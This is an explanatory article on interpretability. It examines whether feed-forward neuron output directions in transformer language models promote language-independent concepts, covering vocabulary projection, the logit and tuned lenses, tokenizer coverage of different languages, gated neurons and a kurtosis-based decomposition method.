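# Whether Feed-Forward Layer Outputs in Language Models Encode Language-Independent Concepts

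## How a feed-forward layer writes into a language model's state

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer. Most of the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) in a standard transformer are in its feed-forward layers. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) puts the share at two-thirds. A feed-forward layer consists of thousands of small units called neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, to the model's running state, scaled by an amount that depends on the text. This makes some words more likely to come next and others less likely, and researchers can compute a ranked list of those words from the weights alone.

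Suppose one neuron's list begins with "not", German "nicht", Russian "не" and Chinese "不". This is consistent with the neuron encoding the idea of negation while other parts of the model determine the output language. It is also consistent with the neuron encoding several separate words that happen to be useful in the same places.

The same question arises with real neurons. In *Bridging the Language Gap*, Sun, Huang and colleagues studied why a model can answer a question correctly in English but get it wrong in Italian. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, they found a neuron whose top tokens include "Washington", "DC" and 华盛顿, the Chinese name for Washington. The sentences that activate it most strongly include Italian, Spanish and English ones about the American capital. They call such neurons language-agnostic. However, the top tokens are only in English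 and Chinese, and they also include 京, which means "capital" and forms part of the name of Beijing.

### Tokens, the residual stream and the final scores

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A program called a tokenizer, which developers fix before training starts, splits the text into tokens from a set vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A token often includes the space before it, so "Washington" with and without a leading space are separate entries, and the lower-case spelling is another. All three appear in the list for the neuron that Sun and colleagues describe.

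For each token in the text the model looks up a vector, the token's embedding. In the smallest GPT-2 this vector has 768 numbers. It is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps for each token position and to which every layer adds its output. The layers come in pairs, and each pair makes up one transformer block. First an attention layer brings in information from earlier positions in the text. Then the feed-forward layer processes each position separately, with no access to the others:

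x′ = x + Attention(x and the earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + FFN(x′)

The next block repeats both steps, starting from x″. Both steps are additions. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for finding and changing the working parts of language models, treats this as critical for analysis. The state at any depth is the embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. A layer can't erase what an earlier one wrote, but it can add something that cancels it. The formulas omit the normalization that rescales vectors between layers, as do most papers on the subject, to keep the algebra simple.

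After the last block the model has to turn the residual stream into a prediction. It does so with the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The model takes the dot product of the final residual stream with each of these vectors (multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results). That gives one score per token, known as a logit. A function named softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

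probability of token w = exp(score of w) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

In a vocabulary of only "not", "nicht" and "cat", softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If a neuron adds a vector that raises the score of "nicht" by 1, the probabilities become 47%, 47% and 6%. The probability of "not" falls even though its score hasn't changed, because the probabilities must add up to one.

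The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so if we ignore normalization, the final score of "nicht" is the sum of separate contributions from the embedding, every attention layer and every neuron. It is therefore reasonable to ask how a single neuron affects a single word's score. The neuron's contribution includes only its direct effect, since later layers also take its output as part of their input and may respond to it.

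### The feed-forward formula

A feed-forward layer in the original design has two weight matrices with a simple function between them. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write it as a sum over neurons:

FFN(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ = Σᵢ mᵢ vᵢ

Here x is the residual stream at one position. The key vector kᵢ holds the input weights of neuron i, and its dot product with x is large when the two point in similar directions. The layer then applies the function f to this dot product. In older models f is often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the coefficient mᵢ, a single number that varies with the input. The layer multiplies each output direction vᵢ by its coefficient and adds up the products. The key vectors and output directions are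 weights, so they stay the same after training.

The name "key" comes from a comparison with a lookup table, in which a key that matches the query returns a stored value. In a 2020 paper, Geva and colleagues tested how far this comparison holds in a 16-layer model trained on English Wikipedia text. They sampled ten neurons from each layer and collected the 25 text openings that produced the highest coefficients for each neuron. Graduate students then looked for patterns in these openings and found at least one for every neuron. One neuron in layer 13, for example, had high coefficients on openings that end partway through a time range, such as "Weekend tolls are in effect from 7:00 pm Friday until". In the lower layers, a neuron's openings mostly shared their last word, while in the upper layers they more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

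The average neuron in this model, however, responded to 3.6 patterns. On a typical input, between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer had a coefficient above zero, so the layer's output combined hundreds of contributions. In at least 68% of cases, the token ranked highest by the layer's total output was not ranked highest by any single neuron in it. A layer can therefore rank another word highest even when one of its active neurons has an output direction that raises the score of "not".

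### Gated layers in current models

Most current models use a modified layer that goes back to Noam Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). It has a third weight matrix, the gate, so each neuron has two key vectors in place of one. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) sets out the arithmetic for a single neuron. With gᵢ for the gate's key vector, the coefficient becomes:

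mᵢ = Swish(x · gᵢ) × (x · kᵢ)

Swish(z) is z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), a smooth relative of ReLU. It is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. The version that uses Swish is called SwiGLU. Meta's Llama models use it, as do OLMo, PaLM and, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), Qwen. Google's Gemma models use GeGLU, which replaces Swish with a slightly different curve.

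Gating changes only the coefficient mᵢ. Each neuron still contributes mᵢvᵢ, and the layer still adds these products. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025), a study of how multilingual models move between languages internally, uses the same sum for gated layers, with the new coefficient. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) likewise treats a gated neuron as two input vectors and one output vector. Findings about output directions in GPT-2 and in Llama 3.1 therefore concern the same kind of vector.

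With ReLU, the coefficient is never negative, so a neuron can only add its output direction or contribute nothing. A gated neuron can also subtract that direction, which matters for interpretation. Suppose the gate's dot product is 2, which Swish turns into about 1.76. If the other dot product is 3, the coefficient is about 5.3; if it is −3, the coefficient is about −5.3. When the coefficient is negative, the neuron lowers the scores of the tokens at the top of its list and raises the scores of those at the bottom. A gated neuron whose top tokens all mean "not" could therefore make "not" less likely in some texts.

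*Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports 458,752 feed-forward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B (14,336 in each of its 32 layers) and 737,280 in Gemma 3 12B.

Most of these parts have several names in the literature. "FFN" and "MLP" refer to the same layer. "Neuron" usually means the whole unit (its input weights and output direction), though some authors use it for the coefficient alone.

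| Term | Other names in papers | Symbol | Changes with the input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | hidden state, token representation | x | yes |
| Feed-forward layer | FFN, MLP | FFN(x) | its output does |
| Key vector | key, input vector, gate vector | kᵢ, gᵢ | no |
| Coefficient | activation, memory coefficient | mᵢ | yes |
| Output direction | value vector, output vector | vᵢ | no |
| Unembedding matrix | output embedding matrix | U or E | no |

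### One vocabulary for many languages

A multilingual model has a single vocabulary for all its languages, and how developers build it affects which words can appear in a neuron's list. The most common method is byte-pair encoding. As *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes it, the procedure starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighboring tokens in a body of text into a new token. For example, it might merge "n" and "o" into "no" early on, and later merge "no" and "t" into "not". It stops when the vocabulary reaches its planned size.

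Developers usually run this procedure once, on pooled text from all the languages. *Multilingual Tokenization through the Lens of Indian Languages* (2025) points out that pooling can favor the languages with the most text. If most of the text is English, most of the frequent pairs are too, and English words fill the vocabulary. A word from a language with little text seldom goes through enough merges to become one token, so the tokenizer splits it into fragments.

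*Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) reports that Odia, a language of eastern India, needs about ten times as many tokens as English for the same content, although the number of characters is similar. Hindi needs over four times as many, even though Hindi text is not scarce. The paper finds that a language's writing system predicts fragmentation better than the amount of available data does. Many languages with far less text than Hindi are much less fragmented because they use the Latin alphabet.

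The whole words a neuron can promote depend on the model's vocabulary. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) compares three models' vocabularies on 1,997 sentences in parallel translation. The average Qwen2.5 token covers 4.7 characters in English but only 0.7 to 1.1 in four Indic languages. For Vietnamese, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, Qwen2.5 needs 38–58% fewer tokens than the better of two older models with 32,000-token vocabularies, LLaMA 7B and Mistral 7B. For the other ten languages in the comparison, it needs 3–11% fewer. A Qwen neuron can therefore promote many more whole Chinese words than a LLaMA 7B neuron can, which may partly explain why Chinese entries are so prominent in the Washington neuron's list.

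Telugu, a language of southern India, is close to the worst case for interpreting a neuron from the list of tokens whose scores it raises. When a character is missing from the vocabulary, LLaMA 7B and Mistral 7B represent it with the raw bytes that computers use to store it. These bytes make up 90% of LLaMA's tokens for Telugu and 58% of Mistral's. The standard encoding stores a Telugu letter as three bytes, the first of which is the same for every letter in Telugu, Hindi, Tamil and Thai. If a neuron in LLaMA 7B raises the score of that first byte, a reader of the list can't tell whether the neuron is promoting a Telugu word for "not" or an unrelated Thai word. The absence of a Telugu word from the list is therefore weak evidence that the neuron has nothing to do with Telugu.

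Giving more of the vocabulary to neglected languages would let more of their words be single tokens, but it would not link words that mean the same thing. *Parallel Tokenizers* (2025) notes that vocabularies balanced in this way often hold tokens of equivalent meaning as separate entries. "Not" and "nicht" each have their own vector in the unembedding matrix, and nothing in the transformer's design ties the two together. A single output direction raises the scores of both words only if its dot product with each vector is positive. Training can produce this by giving the two vectors a shared component and pointing the output direction along it, or by making the output direction the sum of two unrelated parts, one for each word.

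## Reading an output direction as a list of promoted tokens

To get a neuron's token list, such as the one with "Washington" and 华盛顿 near the top, researchers use the vocabulary projection: they multiply the neuron's output direction by the unembedding matrix and sort the tokens by score. Geva and colleagues gave the usual justification for this method in 2022, which relies only on the additive structure of the residual stream and one property of the exponential function.

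### From a vector to a ranking

Let e_w be the vector for token w in the unembedding matrix, and x the residual stream before the neuron acts. The neuron adds m·v, its output direction times its coefficient. If we ignore normalization and the response of later layers, the score of w becomes:

e_w · (x + m v) = e_w · x + m (e_w · v)

Softmax takes the exponential of each score, and the exponential of a sum is a product:

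exp(e_w · (x + m v)) = exp(e_w · x) × exp(m e_w · v)

The neuron therefore multiplies the unnormalized probability of w, its value before softmax divides by the total, by exp(m e_w · v).

The exponent has two parts, e_w · v and the coefficient m. Geva and colleagues call e_w · v the static score, which depends only on the weights. The coefficient is the same for every token on a given text. A larger positive m increases the differences between tokens without changing their order, so one ranked list can describe a neuron across many texts. In their 2020 paper, they also used softmax to turn each output direction into a probability distribution. They warned that these probabilities are uncalibrated because the real coefficient would sharpen or flatten them, but the ranking doesn't depend on it.

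The 2022 paper treats a positive score as raising a token's probability and a negative score as lowering it. This is strictly true only before softmax divides by the new total. A token gains probability if its factor exceeds the vocabulary average, weighted by each token's previous probability. A token with a small positive score can therefore lose probability when other tokens have large ones. Adding the same amount to every static score has no effect, because only the differences between scores affect the ratios between tokens' probabilities.

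### A vocabulary of four words

Suppose a toy model has a residual stream of three numbers and a vocabulary of four tokens: the English words "not" and "dog" and their Portuguese translations, "não" and "cão". In each token's vector, the first number is large for negation, the second is 1 for English and −1 for Portuguese, and the third is large for dogs. One neuron has the output direction v = (1, 0, 0).

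| Token | Token vector | Static score | Factor when m = 0.5 | Factor when m = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 2.72 | 0.37 |
| não | (2, −1, 0) | 2 | 2.72 | 0.37 |
| dog | (0, 1, 2) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| cão | (0, −1, 2) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both words for "not" score 2 and both words for "dog" score 0. With a coefficient of 0.5, the neuron multiplies the unnormalized probabilities of "not" and "não" by e, about 2.72. If all four tokens start at 25%, each word for "not" rises to 36.6% and each word for "dog" falls to 13.4%.

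This direction promotes "not" and "não" equally, so the rest of the residual stream determines which of them ranks higher. Suppose earlier layers have processed an English text and left the residual stream at (0, 1, 0). "Not" and "dog" then start at 44% each, and the Portuguese words at 6% each. After the neuron adds 0.5v, "not" has 64.4%, "dog" 23.7%, "não" 8.7% and "cão" 3.2%. In a Portuguese text, with the residual stream at (0, −1, 0), the same addition raises "não" to 64.4% and "not" to 8.7%.

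Another neuron has the output direction (1, 1, 0), which gives static scores of 3 for "not", 1 for "não" and "dog", and −1 for "cão". If the four tokens start out equally likely and the neuron's coefficient is 0.5, "not" rises from 25% to 53.4%, while "não" falls to 19.7% despite its positive score. A reader who sees "não" near the top of this neuron's list could easily conclude that the neuron promotes the Portuguese word, but on this input it lowers that word's probability.

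### Negative coefficients

A negative coefficient reverses the whole list. With a coefficient of −0.5, the first neuron multiplies the unnormalized probabilities of "not" and "não" by about 0.37. If the four tokens start with equal probabilities, the two negation tokens fall to 13.4% each and the two dog tokens rise to 36.6% each, even though the dog tokens' static scores are zero.

How often this matters depends on the function that produces the coefficient. ReLU never produces a negative coefficient, but GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU whose output can fall to about −0.17. Geva and colleagues found in 2022 that neurons with negative coefficients are still sometimes among the ten largest contributors to a GPT-2 layer's output. Because GELU's negative values are so small, such a neuron must have a long output direction, or the layer's other coefficients must also be small.

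Some evidence suggests that models rely on these small negative values. The dot product before the function is applied is usually called the *pre-activation*. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) set only the negative pre-activations to zero in a small group of neurons. This harmed the model's predictions and grammar far more than doing the same to randomly chosen neurons. The neurons responsible were mainly in early layers.

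Gated neurons, whose negative coefficients can be large, also have a symmetry that ReLU neurons lack. Gerstner and Schütze describe it in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. If we reverse the signs of both the key vector k and the output direction v, the two changes cancel:

Swish(x · g) × (x · (−k)) × (−v) = Swish(x · g) × (x · k) × v

The two versions of the neuron behave identically on every text, but one has "not" and "não" at the top of its list and the other has them at the bottom. Training could have produced either. If the two versions were equally common, a search for negation neurons that checks only top tokens would miss half of them.

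The gate can also reverse the sign by itself. Swish is slightly negative when its input is slightly negative, and multiplying it by a positive second dot product gives a negative coefficient. Gerstner and Schütze found neurons for which this matters, and they caution against treating Swish like ReLU.

Recent work therefore looks at both ends of the list. Avrahamy and colleagues, who study Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, treat the highest-scoring tokens as those a neuron promotes and the lowest-scoring tokens as those it suppresses. They generate two descriptions of when each neuron responds, one for positive coefficients and one for negative coefficients.

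### Allowing for normalization

The derivation above left out the final normalization, which comes between the last block and the unembedding matrix. In GPT-2, it subtracts the mean of the residual stream vector's entries from each entry, divides the results by a measure of their spread, and multiplies each entry by its own fixed weight, called the gain. On a given text, the division scales every token's score by the same factor, so it changes how strongly a neuron acts but not the order of the tokens in its list. The subtraction and the gain can change that order.

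For example, the plain list for the neuron with direction (1, 1, 0) has "not" first, with "não" and "dog" tied for second. Suppose the gain is (1, 3, 1), so that the model triples the second number before computing scores. The effective direction is then (1, 3, 0), and the scores become 5 for "not", 3 for "dog", −1 for "não" and −3 for "cão". The neuron looked like a negation neuron with a mild preference for English, but with the gain included it is mainly an English neuron. The same gain leaves the direction (1, 0, 0) unchanged.

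Geva and colleagues compared the top 30 tokens for every output direction in GPT-2 with and without normalization. They divided the number of tokens that appeared on both lists by the number that appeared on at least one. The average was 64.5%, or about 23 or 24 shared tokens out of 30. The overlap between real output directions and random vectors was close to zero. They concluded that projecting without normalization yields the same concepts. That is reasonable for a topic that covers a dozen tokens, but six or seven changed entries out of 30 would be a lot for a list in which each language contributes one or two words.

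Current studies can avoid the problem by including the fixed parts of normalization in the projection. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, subtract the average from the output direction, multiply it by the gain and then apply the unembedding matrix. They keep the 16 highest-scoring and 16 lowest-scoring tokens.

### The logit lens

The same multiplication works on any vector of the right length. Researchers call it the logit lens when they apply it to the residual stream at a middle layer. The result is a list of the tokens the model would favor if it skipped the remaining layers. Zhang and colleagues describe the logit lens as the best-known form of vocabulary projection and list attention outputs among the other things researchers have projected.

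The two uses answer different questions. A neuron's list comes from a weight and is the same for every text. A logit lens reading belongs to one position in one text. If we again leave out normalization, simple arithmetic connects them. A token's logit lens score after a feed-forward layer, minus its score before the layer, equals the sum over all neurons of coefficient times static score:

e_w · x″ − e_w · x′ = Σᵢ mᵢ (e_w · vᵢ)

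In 2020, Geva and colleagues used the logit lens to trace how predictions form in WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on English Wikipedia. For roughly a third of the texts, the model's final top token already ranked first in the bottom few layers, and this share grew quickly from layer 10 on. When a feed-forward layer changed the top token, the new one was usually a token that neither the layer nor the earlier residual stream had ranked first, and rarely the layer's own top token.

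Both uses assume that vectors in the middle of the model have the same meaning as vectors at the end. Geva and colleagues themselves called this assumption naive in 2020. The additive design of the residual stream is some reason to expect it to hold. But an early neuron may write something that is useful to later layers and makes no sense as a list of next words. Zhang and colleagues consider the assumption safer for the residual stream than for parts inside the layers, such as neurons.

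### Comparing promoted tokens with the next word

A direct test of the projection is to compare a neuron's list with the text that activates the neuron. Geva and colleagues did this in 2020 for every neuron in WikiLM. They searched the training data for the text opening that produced each neuron's highest coefficient, then checked whether the neuron's output direction gave its top rank to the token that came next in the text.

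Agreement was almost zero in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 it rose quickly, peaking at about 3.5%. A random guess from WikiLM's vocabulary of 267,744 tokens would be right about 0.0004% of the time, so the peak is nearly 9,000 times the chance rate.

That comparison makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is. "The" makes up roughly one word in twenty of English text, so a set of neurons that all had "the" at the top of their lists would also score a few percent. A stricter test would pair each output direction with text that activates a different neuron. Individual cases do suggest that word frequency doesn't explain the whole result. Geva and colleagues took the 100 output directions that gave the highest probability to their top token, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of them, at least one of the neuron's 50 most activating openings continued with that token. One neuron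 in layer 15 has "part" as its top token, and 92% of its 50 strongest openings continue with "part", as in "owing in large part". The figure is 68% for another neuron, whose top token is "each", but only 4%, or two openings out of 50, for a neuron in layer 12 whose top token is "jail".

The test is also strict because it compares only the top promoted token with the token that came next. A neuron that promotes names of months would fail whenever the text continued with "March" and the list began with "April". The rank of the correct next token also improved through the layers, which a test of only the top token can't show. The near-zero agreement in layers 1 to 10 may mean that the lower layers use a different vector space, as Geva and colleagues suggested, or that their output directions promote groups of related words without singling out the next one.

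Oh and colleagues used another method and found a similar division between layers. They trained a 405-million-parameter model three times and measured how much each neuron changed the next-token scores on texts that activate it. Only about one neuron in twelve changed the scores by more than a quarter of the gap between the top two tokens, and five-sixths of those neurons were in the last quarter of the layers. For the other neurons, the list of promoted tokens describes a small direct effect, and later layers use most of their output.

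### Patterns in the top 30 tokens

For their 2022 paper, Geva and colleagues asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns in the lists. They randomly chose ten output directions from each layer of WikiLM and of the smallest GPT-2, for a total of 160 from WikiLM and 120 from GPT-2, well under 1% of the directions in each model. The students read the top 30 tokens for each direction and looked for patterns that covered at least four of them. They described each pattern and labeled it as semantic (such as mammals) or syntactic (such as past-tense verbs). For WikiLM they could also use a third label, names, because names make up so much of that model's vocabulary.

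The students also read lists from random vectors whose numbers had the same average and spread as those in the real output directions. This control measured how many patterns people find in random lists. The table gives the share of top-30 tokens that fitted some pattern, along with results for the summed output of whole layers.

| Vector | WikiLM | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single output directions | 55.1% | about 37% |
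| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Whole-layer outputs | 39.4% | 46% |
| Whole-layer outputs, without function words and punctuation | 19.7% | 11.8% |

These percentages understate the gap between real and random vectors, because the patterns were of different kinds. In WikiLM, the students found no semantic or syntactic patterns in the random vectors' lists, only patterns of names. In GPT-2, semantic patterns covered 24.9% of the tokens for real vectors and 4% for random ones. Real vectors averaged 1.5 patterns each in WikiLM and 1.1 in GPT-2, compared with about 0.5 for random vectors.

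Some of the lists are easy to interpret. One GPT-2 direction promotes "which", "whose", "whom", "where" and "wherein". Another promotes "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", but also "burgers" and "sushi". One WikiLM direction has "largely", "rapidly", "effectively" and "normally" near the top of its list. Unlike the next-word test, this test found patterns at every depth. Depending on the layer, 40–70% of the listed tokens in WikiLM and 20–65% in GPT-2 belonged to a pattern. This supports the second explanation for the poor agreement in lower layers, that their directions promote groups of related words. Geva and colleagues similarly conclude that output directions represent general concepts more than they favor specific tokens.

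A complete annotation in the paper's appendix, for a direction in layer 6 of WikiLM, shows how much judgment was involved. The student assigned 24 of the 30 tokens to positions and directions ("front", "ahead", "rear", "north", "upstream") and three to naming ("Name", "surname", "name"), one short of the minimum of four. The student left "Etymology" out of the naming group and "hind" out of the positions. WikiLM's lists included automatic dictionary definitions to help with rare words, and the one for "hind" described a spotted fish. The main pattern in this list is hard to dispute, but the exact percentages depend on many small decisions like these.

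Geva and colleagues think their figures are too low because the students had no context, many tokens were rare words or fragments, and some patterns, such as "villages in Europe near rivers", require special knowledge. This is plausible, but a more patient reader would probably find more patterns in the random lists too. In the reported figures, nearly two-thirds of the top tokens in GPT-2 fitted no pattern. A typical list contains a recognizable group of words and many unexplained ones.

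Each direction took a student 8.5 minutes on average. At that rate, the 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B would take about 65,000 hours, so studies of larger models need an automatic measure. Avrahamy and colleagues propose kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest lie close to the average. They tested it on neurons that earlier researchers had selected because each promotes a single clear concept. The median selected neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama 2 7B, and 95% in OLMo 7B. In a newer OLMo model, kurtosis rose sharply early in training and ended up highest in the middle and final layers. Kurtosis measures only how sharply a list stands out, so a direction can also score high by promoting a few defective tokens that the model hardly saw in training. Avrahamy and colleagues had to exclude these tokens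 from their own method.

### Whether the lists predict behavior

If a list describes what a neuron does, raising the neuron's coefficient should make the model produce the listed words, or text with a similar meaning, more often. Geva and colleagues tested this on a 24-layer GPT-2, using 1,225 prompts that tend to produce very toxic continuations. They spent less than five minutes searching the lists for words such as "safe" and "peace", and chose ten output directions with coherent lists. One list has "peaceful", "stable", "healthy" and "calm" at the top. They then fixed the coefficients of these ten neurons, about 0.01% of the total, at 3.

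The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, though the model became modestly worse at predicting text. A filter that blocked a list of banned words reduced the share only to 46.9%. Geva and colleagues also tested ten directions drawn at random from those whose lists an automatic toxicity checker rated as harmless, and these reduced it only to 52.7%. The larger reduction therefore depended on the particular words on the lists, not just on the absence of offensive ones. The experiment shows that people can use the lists to choose neurons with a predictable effect, at least for a broad property like politeness and at coefficients higher than usual.

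The same paper gives a reason to focus on the top of the list in these two models. For each layer, Geva and colleagues took the ten largest contributions, measured by the size of the coefficient times the length of the output direction. They compared tokens that rose to first place and stayed there with tokens that lost first place. In GPT-2, the strongest push a rising token received from any of the ten averaged 8.5, compared with 4.0 for a falling token. The mean over all ten was 1.3 for rising tokens and 0.1 for falling ones. Tokens mostly lost first place because the layer raised others past them, with little direct push downward. The last few layers are an exception, since some of their largest contributions strongly lower the leading token's score.

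### Why the output of a whole layer is harder to read

A layer's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions, but the students' annotations suggest that its token list is less informative than theirs. In GPT-2, 46% of the top tokens for whole-layer outputs fit some pattern, but most of those tokens belonged to a pattern of function words and punctuation, such as "the" and commas. Without that pattern, the share is 11.8% in GPT-2 and 19.7% in WikiLM, no better than for the random vectors.

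One reason is that adding directions together can blur their lists of promoted tokens. In the four-word model, the direction (1, 0, 0) promotes both words for "not", and (0, 0, 1) promotes both words for "dog". Each has a clear list. If both neurons fire with a coefficient of 1, the layer adds (1, 0, 1), and all four tokens score 2. This sum doesn't rank the tokens, and because it raises every score equally, it doesn't change the prediction. A real layer adds up hundreds of contributions. In WikiLM and GPT-2, the ten largest typically made up only about 5% of the total, by the same measure of size, and occasionally more than 10%.

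The other reason is a small number of unusually strong neurons. Geva and colleagues grouped output directions that point in similar ways and found clusters that account for the most extreme scores. Some of these clusters are spread over all layers and promote common words. Others are in the upper layers and promote very rare tokens, without changing the order of the likely ones. The clusters contain 1.7% of the output directions in GPT-2 and 1.1% in WikiLM. They are active mainly on texts of three tokens or fewer, or when the next token is obvious, such as the period at the end of a sentence. When they fire strongly, their tokens fill the top of the layer's list. Geva and colleagues also reported in their 2020 paper that, in the minority of cases where at least one neuron in WikiLM shared its top token with the whole layer, that token was a common function word 60% of the time.

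Studies of multilingual neurons usually project output directions one at a time because a layer's combined output can hide what a single neuron promotes. Words for "not" in several languages could be near the top of one neuron's list but not the layer's, because other neurons promote unrelated tokens.

### What "concept" meant in these experiments

Both models learned almost entirely from English text. In their instructions to the students, Geva and colleagues described each list as "30 words in English". They use "concept" to mean a group of English words that share a topic or grammatical role, like "coffee", "tea" and "soda". A language-independent direction would instead have to promote words from different languages that share one meaning. The 2022 experiment could not detect such a group, so a high score in it would not have been evidence for one.

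The four-word model illustrates this limitation if we remove its two Portuguese words. The direction (1, 0, 0) then gives "not" a score of 2 and "dog" a score of 0, while (1, 1, 0) gives them 3 and 1. The difference is 2 in both cases, so after softmax the two neurons have exactly the same effect on every English text. "Não" and "cão" must be in the vocabulary for us to see that the first neuron treats the languages alike and the second favors English.

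## When the token list misdescribes the direction

A token list can misdescribe an output direction even when the model's vocabulary covers many languages. The projection relies on vectors having the same meaning in the middle of the model as at the end, and one possible cause of the error is that this assumption fails in some layers.

### Early layers and the output vocabulary

A misleading token list is easier to detect for the residual stream than for a single neuron, because researchers can compare a logit lens reading with the model's prediction. The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, but Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that it fails on several other models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top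 token is often the last token the model read.

The readings are also biased toward certain tokens. Belrose and colleagues averaged the logit lens's probabilities over a large amount of text and compared them with the averages at the final layer. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. By comparison, the final predictions of two Pythia models, one 75 times the size of the other, differed by 0.0068 bits. A word near the top of many neurons' lists may therefore be there because the projection favors it in that layer.

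The logit lens's failure on BLOOM matters here because BLOOM is multilingual, with 46 training languages. *Multilingual Learning Strategies in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Basirat, 2025) cites this failure against a study that used the lens to argue that models translate internally into a dominant language. The failure doesn't refute that study, which used other models, trained mainly on English. But it does mean that researchers should check the lens on each model before drawing conclusions about languages.

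Belrose and colleagues propose the tuned lens as a fix. For each layer, they train a matrix A and a constant vector b, then apply the logit lens to Ah + b instead of the residual stream h. Training starts with Ah + b equal to h and adjusts A and b to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction, while the model itself stays fixed. On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had much less bias and predicted text much better than the logit lens.

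The tuned lens doesn't repair the token lists of single directions. In *Query Lens*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026) tested it on directions from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rebuild a model's internal state from a few directions out of a large learned set. In all four models they tested, the tuned lens identified the tokens a direction promotes slightly less well than the plain projection did. They note that A and b were trained on whole residual streams, while a single direction has a different length and structure. The constant b is also a problem because it adds the same scores to every list in a layer.

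Anthropic's 2026 study *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* found that in roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix A changes almost nothing and its advantage comes from the bias b alone. In those layers, the tuned lens's output reflects text in general, regardless of the input. Token lists for early neurons therefore still can't be trusted without further tests. The patterns that graduate students found at every depth of GPT-2 are some encouragement, but the logit lens works on GPT-2, so the result may not hold for models on which it fails.

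### Directions with no readable list

Late layers have unreadable lists too. The table shows eight of the first 20 neurons in layer 13 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model in which layer 13 is close to the end. Entries that look identical differ by a leading space.

| Neuron | Five tokens with the largest scores, ignoring sign | Largest score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | coming, Coming, Coming, coming, Up | 0.312 |
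| 14 | det, det, Det, Det, DET | 0.225 |
| 9 | St, St, st, -st, -St | 0.206 |
| 15 | for, for, For, For, FOR | 0.192 |
| 8 | es, ths, ums, ues, oks | 0.161 |
| 13 | disconnected, connection, connect, 负, disconnect | 0.087 |
| 3 | úp, Sheets, aida, Wire, omb | 0.083 |
| 0 | hazi, unders, Lak, OK, igrants | 0.080 |

The first five neurons in the table stand out. None of the other 15 has a score above 0.107, and most of their lists are unrelated fragments. Even a random direction has a top five, and if its scores across a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens followed a bell curve, the highest would be four to five standard deviations above the average. The scores for neuron 0 fall only from 0.080 to 0.068 over its five tokens, as they would in a list without a real pattern. Across the model, directions that align strongly with a token are mostly in the later layers.

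The score doesn't reliably show whether a neuron's tokens share a meaning. Neuron 14 has a high score, but its list doesn't show whether it promotes "Det" as the beginning of "determine" and "detect" or as the Swedish, Danish and Norwegian word for "it". Neuron 13 has a low score, even though four of its five tokens concern connection. Because this ranking ignores the sign, it can't show whether neuron 13 promotes both "connect" and "disconnect" or raises one and lowers the other.

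### Several meanings in one direction

A list may be unreadable because the direction is a sum of several parts, each of which would have a clear list by itself. Avrahamy and colleagues developed a method called ROTATE to find such parts, using only the model's weights. It relies on kurtosis, which they define for a list of token scores z with average μ and standard deviation σ:

Kurt(z) = average over tokens of ((z − μ)/σ)⁴ − 3

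Suppose a direction gives ten tokens in a vocabulary of 1,000 a score of 1 and the others a score of 0. Its kurtosis is 95, on the scale where a bell curve has a kurtosis of zero. If the direction instead gives a score of 1 to two unrelated groups of ten tokens, its kurtosis falls to 45. A search for directions with higher kurtosis therefore tends to separate the two groups.

For a neuron's weight vector v, the search works as follows:

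1. Start with a random vector h and reflect v in the plane at right angles to it: r = v − 2(h·v / h·h)h. This operation, a Householder reflection, changes the direction of v and keeps its length.
2. Project r onto the vocabulary to get scores z, and adjust h step by step to reduce the loss −λ log(1 + Kurt(z)) + 1 − cos(r, v). The first term rewards high kurtosis. The rest penalizes r for pointing away from v, and the number λ sets the balance.
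3. Save the result, which Avrahamy and colleagues call a vocabulary channel. Then mask the tokens with extreme scores, so that they no longer count toward the kurtosis.
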